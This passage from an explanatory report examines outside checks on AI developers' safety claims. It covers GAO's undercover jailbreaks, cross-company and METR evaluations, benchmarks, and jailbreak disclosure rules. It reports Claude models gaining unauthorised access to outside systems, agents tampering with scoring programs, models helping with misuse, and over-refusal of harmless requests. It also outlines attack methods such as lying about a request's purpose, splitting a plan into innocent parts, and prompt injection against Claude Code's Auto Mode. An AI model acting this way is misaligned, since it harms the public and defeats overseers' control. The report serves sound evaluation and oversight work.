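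One company, which GAO didn't name, discussed more than 300 of the prompts with the agency. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, told FedScoop that, according to the company, about a third got benign answers, a third were refused and a third were redirected to something less harmful. If those proportions are right, the investigators received about a hundred refusals and a hundred redirections. They apparently still had a working account when they got what they wanted.

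That is a weakness in monitoring more than in the model. A company could look for a hundred refusals on one account about explosives or the power grid, without having to judge any single message perfectly. Suspending the account earlier might have interrupted the test, but an attacker could open another one, and a strict rule would also catch some novelists and engineers.

Late detection might still prevent an attack, because a real attacker would need time to buy materials and travel, and the company could alert the police during that time. GAO's tests ended once it had the plans, so they can't show how often that would work.

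### The developers' own figures

According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. GAO says the same test produced a viable attack plan.

Both can be true. Three bad answers may be enough if they supply the parts an attacker couldn't easily find elsewhere. Or much of the plan may have come from answers that OpenAI's policy allows, since a question about a public event or a building's location is usually harmless. That would be more troubling for OpenAI, because a developer that grades replies one at a time could miss a harmful task split into innocent-looking parts.

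Few of the figures that developers had published by the spring measure anything close to what GAO tested. xAI's April 2026 card for Grok 4.20 reported that the model gave harmful answers to almost none of the plain test requests, and to 1% or 2% of requests with a jailbreak in the user's message. At 1% per attempt, 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, though one answer would be less than a whole plan.

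OpenAI's earlier results were worse. The October 2025 version of GPT-5 failed, without a jailbreak, on about 17% of requests about violent wrongdoing. Anthropic's April 2026 results covered elections, a different subject. For Claude and Gemini, the more relevant comparison is with Cisco's conversational attacks, which sometimes worked on Claude models and usually worked on Gemini 3 Pro.

GAO's results don't contradict any of these figures, because none of them measures what a persistent user can get from the finished app.

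### Four successes in four tests

GAO's test shows that these products did not reliably prevent such misuse in spring 2026. It is more convincing than a launch-week screenshot because GAO set the number of platforms and the time limit beforehand and reported every result, so it left out no failed tests.

The undercover test doesn't give a useful success rate for the attacks. Even pooling the four tests leaves a 95% interval of 40% to 100%, and an average over four products and two kinds of attack wouldn't show the rate for any one product or kind of attack.

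GAO also counted a whole project as one trial, with hundreds of messages in at least one case, while developers usually count single requests. GAO's four out of four is therefore not directly comparable with xAI's 1%, because a failure is more likely to occur at some point in a long project than in a single request.

Hassan said that a terrorist could log on and leave with a "concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. GAO's results support that claim as of the spring, at least for someone with its investigators' skill. She also said that if Congress does not act, an attack planned and carried out with AI is a question of "when — not if". That may be right, but it depends on how many people would try and how many would go through with it, which GAO did not measure.

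### Whether a chatbot adds danger over a search engine

None of the information was new, but according to the online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

This claim matters most for judging how dangerous the chatbots are, but GAO's design was not suited to testing it. The agency ran four tests in all, one on each chatbot, so it apparently had no comparison test in which investigators used only a search engine. The "weeks or months" figure looks like an estimate, not a measurement.

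The added danger, often called uplift, is a difference between two chances:

chance of a viable plan with a chatbot − chance of a viable plan with ordinary search

GAO's four successes are evidence only about the first term, the success rate with a chatbot. The difference would be zero if the same investigators could have produced equally good plans from search results in 12 hours, and it could be close to one if they would have failed.

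Even a small comparison group would have helped. GAO could have run four more tests with only a search engine. If all four had failed and chatbots made no difference, the chance of all four successes being in the chatbot group would have been one in 70. If one of the searches had succeeded, the corresponding chance would have been one in 14, which is too high to rule out luck. A study would need about 40 people in each group to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 50% to 80%.

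Such a study would randomly assign people to the groups, give both groups the same goal and time limit, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The comparison group would need a search engine with its AI features switched off, since Google now puts AI-written answers above its results. Recording how long each person took would directly test GAO's claim about speed.

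A feasible plan is also only part of an attack. GAO called information viable if a person would probably be able to carry out plans made with it. The attack's success would still depend on things such as weather, traffic and the police. Better plans would add little danger if most would-be attackers fail for lack of nerve, money or materials. But if many give up because planning is slow and confusing, a chatbot that finishes a plan in an afternoon could add a lot of danger, even though every fact in the plan was already public.

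ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen have used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. It also reports that Anthropic disclosed a failed attempt by users in Yemen to build missiles with its model's help. These cases show that people try to use chatbots to plan attacks and build weapons, but it is much harder to know what they would have managed without one.

### The companies' replies

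All four companies told GAO they had improved their products since the spring, and Google pointed out that the tests had used earlier models. Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings and disputed the comparison between models, but it didn't dispute that a determined tester can sometimes get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. It said it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail.

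FAR.AI's July test, which included requests about explosives, is a partial check on the claims of improvement. Its results are consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI told GAO, but it still found universal jailbreaks for explosives in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google and SpaceXAI have since released newer models. FAR.AI also used fixed attacks through the developer interface, so only a repeat of GAO's test would show how well today's apps resist an investigator who improvises.

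Brinsa doubts that more layers of the same kind would help. Safeguards infer a user's intent from what the user writes, so a patient liar may get past every layer. Walsh similarly told FedScoop that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology".

The argument is weaker for safeguards that ignore motive, such as the Anthropic filter that blocked all of FAR.AI's plain requests, whether or not they stated a harmful purpose. But such a filter would be less effective against a plan pieced together from questions that each look harmless.

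GAO's report has no recommendations section, but in its concluding observations the agency warns that misuse of the technology is a growing risk to national and economic security. GAO normally reviews government programmes, not private products. In an earlier overview of malicious uses of generative AI, it wrote that developers' incentives favour performance over security, and asked how benchmarks or auditing tools could help find weaknesses. Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks.

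## Tests by a rival developer and by evaluators with inside access

GAO's investigators hid their identities and saw only what a paying customer sees. Other outsiders test with the developer's consent. They may get a model with some of its filters turned off, internal records, or answers from staff, but the developer often has some say over what they publish.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

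In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards to keep filters from interfering, so the results reflect the models' trained behaviour more than the finished products.

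OpenAI's main jailbreak test used 60 forbidden questions, with about 20 variations of each. The models that reason before answering resisted most of the attacks, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the two Claude models, but after reading through the failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automated grader.

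The grader recognised blunt refusals but sometimes marked answers as failures when they steered a request towards something harmless. It made this mistake more often with Claude. In one case, a landlord prejudiced against families and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of admitting this. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed, while Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, such as income and rental history, and was marked as a failure.

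OpenAI's scoring rule made these mistakes more costly. It averaged the safety scores of only the most harmful tenth of the attempts. Suppose that a model answered all 1,200 or so prompts safely, and that the grader wrongly marked 2% of the answers, or 24, as completely harmful. An average over all the answers would be 0.98. The worst tenth is 120 answers, which would include all 24 mistakes, so the score would be

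1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.80

OpenAI presents its conclusion about the gap as a judgement, not a corrected score. If its staff read only the answers marked as failures, they would have missed any harmful answers that the grader had passed. The judgement is still credible because OpenAI was discounting most of its own models' lead.

Models with similar averages can also have different weaknesses. Claude was most vulnerable to requests rephrased as questions about the past, which o3 resisted better. o3 failed mostly on encoded text, a few translations and combined attacks.

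Some of OpenAI's tests may have favoured Claude. In one, users tried to talk the model out of following its system prompt. Red-teamers had developed these conversations against particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them unchanged on Claude, which scored higher than o3. OpenAI says this was to be expected because the attacks had been adapted only to its own models.

In another test, the system prompt told the model to act as a maths tutor and not give away the answer, and users invented reasons why it should. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning on. OpenAI's models can also take separate instructions from an app's developer, but OpenAI left these out of the comparison because Claude had no equivalent. With these instructions, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Leaving them out made the comparison more even but less like how a business would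 use OpenAI's models.

### Wrong answers and no answers

OpenAI also tested how often the models made up facts when they couldn't browse the web. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as Claude but also made up more facts. On a set of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

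Claude therefore looks much more truthful than o3 if a tester counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, but about the same if the tester counts only the questions each model answered. This choice can reverse a ranking, as it does for the two Claude models on music questions. The last two rows are calculated from OpenAI's rates.

| Music questions | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 81% | 62% |
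| Correct, of those answered | 25% | 50% |
| Correct, of all questions | 5% | 19% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 14% | 19% |

Sonnet 4 gave fewer wrong answers than Opus 4, but only because it answered half as often. When it did answer, it was half as likely as Opus 4 to be right.

OpenAI said such questions were almost trivial for current models with browsing on. The test therefore measured how a model behaves when it lacks information, not how often users would get a wrong answer.

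### What Anthropic found

Anthropic used simulated scenarios to test for misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). It found o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, according to an unofficial summary, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, which included giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

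OpenAI and Anthropic tested o4-mini differently, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. OpenAI found the model generally robust against jailbreaks in a test that used a fixed set of disguised questions. Anthropic found it too ready to help with misuse in scenarios that often involved long conversations, as VentureBeat reports. Cisco later found that many models that resist single messages give way in conversation, and o4-mini may have been one of them.

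OpenAI accepted the findings on misuse. It said they broadly matched its own efforts to reduce disallowed content and that GPT-5, which it had released in the meantime, did much better. Anthropic's tests exposed a weakness in o4-mini that OpenAI's jailbreak scores did not show. Although neither company had reason to favor a competitor, each found that the other's models did better than its own on some tests.

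### Hours needed to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute tests models for developers, sometimes before release, and reports weaknesses so the developers can fix them. Davies, whose team does this work, said in a talk after GPT-5's release that the team had found a universal jailbreak, not just a way to get one offensive reply, for every model it had tried.

As a rough measure of robustness, Davies uses the time his team needs to break a model.

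| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | over 42 |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is real progress, but seven hours is closer to the time needed to find a jailbreak than the time needed to use one. The team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew. Anyone who learned of the attack on the newer model might be able to reuse it in minutes, unless the developer had fixed the weakness.

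Davies attributes the progress to companies' investment in filters and safety training. In a competition his institute ran with Gray Swan, more capable models were only somewhat more robust. The comparison within one model supports his view more strongly, because the model's general ability was the same for both kinds of request and so can't explain why biology took 30 times as long. FAR.AI's results also fit his explanation, since Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up best in biology too.

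The notes to Adam Gleave's 2026 interview put the time for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at weeks, so times may have risen further since the talk. But the comparison is loose, because FAR.AI and the institute may set different targets and have different skills.

The institute's times are also hard to compare with developers' figures because Davies does not name the models. The times include thinking and writing, so they can't be converted into attack success rates without the number of attempts. A developer that reported a rate of either 1% or 0.01% for the seven-hour model could therefore be right.

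Developers who publish outside findings also choose what to present alongside them. Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5 reported both that an outside partner found no compliance with hacking requests and that the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Both findings could be true, because the partner tried public techniques, while experts can also invent new attacks. xAI's card for Grok 4.20, by contrast, left out its outside evaluators' results.

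Davies says a model can look very robust in its system card, yet people post harmful answers from it online soon after launch. He explains that the company may have spent months protecting the model against biological misuse, while the people posting screenshots ask about something else.

### METR's review of a "low" risk

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed claims that nobody could check just by sending a model harmful requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low for the company's models as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had previously called this risk "very low", as a security blogger points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

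In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

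Anthropic had made several arguments for its rating, including that the models probably could not do much harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop many kinds of harm. An outsider can doubt some of these arguments and still accept the rating if another is strong enough.

A simplified calculation shows how. The chance of catastrophe is roughly

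chance that a model could cause one × chance that it would try × chance that safeguards would fail

Each chance assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The numbers below are invented and are neither Anthropic's nor METR's.

| | Could cause it | Would try | Safeguards fail | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, current model | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Reviewer, current model | 1% | 70% | 70% | 0.49% |
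| Developer, fully capable model | 100% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Reviewer, fully capable model | 100% | 70% | 70% | 49% |

The developer and the reviewer, METR, agree almost exactly about the current model, but their estimates for a model capable enough to cause a catastrophe differ by a factor of 49. A company that read only METR's conclusion might therefore keep relying on safeguards that METR did not trust, even as models became that capable.

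Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. METR based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, which is useful evidence about Opus 4.6 but poor evidence about a more capable successor. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that a separate risk, that of AI automating research, was very low.

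The August review also drew on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could have followed every step of the argument and still trusted the monitoring too much.

### What access adds

An evaluator who can ask questions can also find out what a report leaves out. For the March version of its sabotage review, METR saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also interviewed staff for an earlier review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

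Preparing records for an outside evaluator can uncover a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some relevant transcripts, which the company identified in August while assembling records for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

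Outsiders could hardly have discovered this by testing the public model. The August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical or biological misuse, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. Outsiders could hardly have discovered that gap either. Tests on the public interface might have shown more harmful answers, but not why they had got through or for how long.

Evaluators with inside access can also find that a published figure is technically right but misleading. Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company acknowledged the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two"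 would have been more informative.

### What access may cost

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's August risk review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments led to small changes, mostly in wording, but none to METR's conclusions. They call the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but could do little to check the evidence itself.

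On 15 October, five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), giving a METR team access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic gave up its veto under the new terms but can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

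Although METR had closer access, the public could not see most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed in November that Anthropic had redacted this evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, it had the right to redact anything not already public, which went beyond the categories announced in October.

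The lightweight review had appeared without redactions even though Anthropic could have blocked it. This was probably because METR had seen less that Anthropic wanted to protect. As an evaluator learns more about how a company builds its models, the company has a commercial reason to withhold more of the evaluator's evidence, and readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer.

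Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against relying on METR as a check on the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has criticised Anthropic's reports, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it, but they could still affect how readily it gives the company the benefit of the doubt. The objection about authority is harder to answer, since METR can't require Anthropic to fix problems or to keep giving it access.

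Even a fully independent evaluator needs a testable claim. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. For example, two careful people could read all of Anthropic's files and disagree about whether they show a "low risk of catastrophe".

A jailbreak figure is much easier to check. An evaluator inside SpaceXAI could test the disputed 0.73% figure for Grok 4.5 by looking up how many requests the company used, which attacks it tried and whether the filters were on, then running the test again.

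## Shared benchmarks, disclosure rules and outside audits

Few outsiders will get an employee's access to a developer's records, so the more common remedy is a test whose result both sides could accept. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) ran 24 language models on five public benchmarks because nothing ensured that major models were tested on the same ones. It cited other researchers' count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 were in use on leading models by March 2024.

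Two safety tests can use the same list of requests and still produce scores that can't be compared. Mazeika and colleagues combined HarmBench's requests with 16 attack methods and graded the answers with their own classifier. Stanford's HELM leaderboard sends the same requests without any attack method and uses a different grader, so a model can have two very different "HarmBench" scores. Cisco and DeepSeek both used HarmBench in the dispute over DeepSeek-R1, but neither company's figures could be used to confirm or refute the other's.

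Conley and Chang propose a reporting standard instead of a single test. It would list attack success rates for single messages and for conversations side by side, broken down by strategy, and require a review of any model whose two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. That threshold would flag eight of the nine models for which they give both rates or the difference, all but Claude Opus 4.5, so the side-by-side figures would be more useful than the flag.

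### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI already use Gray Swan's prompt-injection attacks in their system cards. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, each with every result the company has for that model. The attacks come from Gray Swan's public competitions.

Gray Swan keeps the test items private, as MLCommons does with its attacks, so that developers can't train on them. As a result, a developer who disputes a score can't rerun the test. Gray Swan accepts error reports and publishes a log of changes, but a company can hardly report errors in questions it hasn't seen.

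The chemical and biological benchmarks cover 54 models and use single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks. The score is the chance that an attack breaks the safeguards in one attempt.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

All three models did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry. FAR.AI had found the opposite in July, when it found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in chemistry but none in biology. The two results cover different models and use different measures. A model can occasionally fail on many biology requests even if no single attack works on most of them.

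Ten independent attempts would break Neon's chemical safeguards up to 44% of the time and Astra's up to 13% of the time.

Success rates also depend on what Gray Swan counts as an attempt. In its November 2026 competition, each user message was one attempt, and 157,308 of about 5.7 million succeeded, or 2.8%. A contestant who broke a model with the tenth message of a conversation would have a success rate of 10% by that count, but 100% if the whole conversation counted as one attempt. Readers need to know which count applies to compare the tracker's multi-turn results with a developer's.

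To contradict Neon's 5.7%, Google would have to publish a per-attempt rate for chemical requests under comparable attacks, with the same safeguards running. Developers' cards seldom include one. OpenAI's static jailbreak results for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, covered biology, violence and cybersecurity, but not chemistry. For Grok 4.5, SpaceXAI published a chemical weapons rate measured without a jailbreak, and a jailbreak rate without naming the subjects tested. The tracker therefore mostly fills a gap in what developers report about chemical misuse under attack.

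The tracker also covers behaviour unrelated to refusals. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst as agents.

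### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched its own safety ranking on the same day. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score built from five tests, four of them adapted from public ones:

- FORTRESS, by Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *FORTRESS*, which has 500 adversarial prompts written by experts, each with its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the answer
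- CyberSecEval, on cybersecurity
- Iris Safety
- OR-Bench, which uses requests that sound dangerous but are nearly or entirely safe
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, the firm's own test of whether refusals hold under common attack techniques

The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with hacking, self-harm, child abuse and weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where people disagree about the right answer or the answer depends on context.

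Unlike FAR.AI's leaderboard, Artificial Analysis's index also penalises a model for refusing harmless requests. It averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to the first.

The penalty for over-refusal is worth having. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 models and found that those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests. A model could score 99.3 for safety while refusing one in three harmless requests.

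But a combined score can hide the number a buyer most needs. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 90. A model that refuses 87.5% and answers 95% also scores 90, although it answers two and a half times as many harmful requests. Neither total can be compared with a developer's refusal rate. Deniz and colleagues tried 10,000 random sets of weights on their own results and found that models stayed in the same broad tier, but their order within it depended on the weights.

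Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces and open-weight models on local copies without filters. A motivated attacker could reach the models in these ways, so the comparison is a fair measure of misuse, though not of training alone. The firm also separately checks whether the interface blocked a request or the model refused it. A blocked request does no harm, whatever the model would have answered, but the distinction matters to a business that gets the same model from another cloud provider, where the developer's filters may not run.

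For chemistry, the index's narrow scope leaves out the hardest questions, where the same answer could help a legitimate researcher or a poisoner. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents a benchmark for these questions, which the data company Scale AI built with advice from the US government's testing centre. FAR.AI's expert reviewers agreed less about chemistry than about most other subjects, so the main difficulty may be agreeing on the right answers.

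### Earlier disputes on a common test

A common test would have helped most where the two sides asked roughly the same question and used different attacks or settings.

| Dispute | Would a common test have settled it? |
|---|---|
| SplxAI and xAI on Grok 4 | Yes, if it covered the model with and without a system prompt |
| FAR.AI and SpaceXAI on Grok 4.5 | Largely, if it gave average success rates under attack for each subject |
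| FAR.AI and MLCommons on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Only if it included the public jailbreak that FAR.AI used |
| Amazon's exploit and the claims for Claude Fable 5 | No, because the request looked like ordinary repair work |
| Claude's answers about voting | No, because a test of refusals doesn't check facts |
| GAO's undercover test | No, because the plans came from long, improvised conversations |

A third party's average for Grok 4.5 on chemical and cyber requests could have been compared with SpaceXAI's 0.73%. If that average had been 5%, SpaceXAI would have had to explain the difference or name the subjects on which Grok did better.

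DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results show the risk of relying on such averages. The model did better under attack than without one on MLCommons's shared benchmark, but a public jailbreak worked on it every time in *Security Stress Test*. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard partly avoids this problem because it depends on whether any easily found attack works, not on how well attacks work on average.

Hiring an outside tester doesn't prevent later tests from contradicting the result. Anthropic commissioned a firm to test prompt injection against Auto Mode, a setting in its coding tool Claude Code that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and that no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small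 number of attempts. He arranged the material so that the agent's own reasonable steps ended in running an attacker's code, without giving it any harmful instruction.

If all 720 runs were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. But each of the 72 scenarios was run ten times, and runs of the same scenario are not independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to 5%. Neither limit covers kinds of attack that the scenarios left out, such as Rehberger's, so Rehberger's result doesn't contradict the finding of zero successes.

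### What testers stand to gain

Many outside testers sell protection, so alarming results are good advertising for them. TELUS Digital's *GenAI safety (GAS) model benchmark* opens by asking whether the reader's AI is secure "or do you just hope it is?" and says that every model it tested was exploitable. That may well be true, but a company that sells tests also has a commercial interest in reporting it.

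The common benchmarks have a milder form of the same problem. Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia, Microsoft and 24 other organisations on the list of risks that accompanies its index, and says that industry partners identified the harms of most concern. Cisco, Gray Swan and HiddenLayer sell security products. Nvidia, Microsoft and Reflection develop models, so they have an interest in which harms count. On 1 December, Nvidia also released a set of tools for testing models. IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, says that customers can find a model's weaknesses, retrain the model and test it again, using models and tools that Cisco contributed. Gray Swan's tracker now includes prompt-injection results for an Nvidia model labelled Cygnet, the name of Gray Swan's own protection product. Some of the organisations involved therefore sell a remedy for low scores, although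 this does not show that any score is wrong.

Testers who depend on developers have the opposite incentive. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from donations by OpenAI employees. It received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations. It promises to disclose the payment for any future paid evaluation and to require the developer to do the same.

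Transluce wrote this policy to meet AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard leaves large gaps. Its employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also thinks no such rule can address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. This objection is the strongest, because an evaluator could disclose every payment and still soften a finding to keep its access. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether Anthropic's arrangements for outside evaluators will create meaningful oversight.

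FAR.AI has similar ties. It tests models for OpenAI and other developers before release, and OpenAI's model was one of the two at the top of FAR.AI's July ranking. But FAR.AI has also published unflattering results about OpenAI's safeguards, and anyone who doubts the ranking can check it against Gray Swan's.

### Obstacles to reporting a jailbreak

An outsider without such ties may find it hard to report anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the obstacles in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models.

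Researchers who try to get harmful answers from a model break the developer's usage policies, so they risk losing their accounts or worse. Some companies promise a "safe harbour", under which they won't take action against people who look for security flaws in good faith, but they often exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that carry this protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta all exclude jailbreaks from whatever vulnerability-reporting programmes they have.

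Google instead points users to buttons in its products that let them flag a bad answer but not describe the method that produced it. SpaceXAI provides an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The next month xAI published its jailbreak rates for Grok 4.1, none above 2%. His jailbreak presumably worked on an earlier version, but customers reading those rates might have wanted to know about it.

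OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers first have to be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing even jailbreaks it has fixed without the company's consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers and findings. It isn't clear that a researcher could warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. The companies also decide for themselves how severe each reported jailbreak is, using criteria the researchers can't see.

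Nondisclosure agreements in bounty programmes distort the public record. A developer can announce that no participant found a universal jailbreak, but a participant who does find one has agreed not to disclose it.

Secrecy makes sense while a jailbreak still works, but much less once the company has fixed it. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that a company can do without secrecy. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. However, the programme doesn't pay for reports and covers only hacking.

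Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix is in place or a set period has passed. They also propose an independent clearinghouse that would take reports, grade them by one public standard and warn every affected developer at once. They based the idea on CERT/CC, a centre that has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but it depends on developers choosing to respond.

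The clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. These figures would be a useful check on the developer's own, but a clearinghouse holding working jailbreaks for every major model would be an attractive target for thieves.

### Audits and legal duties

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the parent of SpaceXAI) had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards exist.

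The commitments are voluntary, and the announced deadlines are for hiring auditors and setting standards, not for publishing the auditors' findings. Auditors of internal controls could also find every procedure in order without testing a single jailbreak. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House is not publishing its framework for evaluating frontier AI, so outsiders can't use the government's methods to make comparisons.

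The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. It too is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models promise to have qualified independent evaluators test those models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no suitable evaluator can be found. The developers send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that includes any available reports from the evaluators. They have to update the model report if new evidence suggests that their risk assessment was materially inaccurate.

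Signatories publish a summary of the report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove sensitive details. An outside result that contradicted a developer's figure could therefore reach the regulator but never appear in the system card.

The code's signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not endangering public safety. Companies can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days after learning of it. These protections are close to the safe harbour that researchers have asked for, but cover only evaluators of serious, large-scale risks. xAI signed the chapter containing these protections in 2025, while Meta refused to sign the code.

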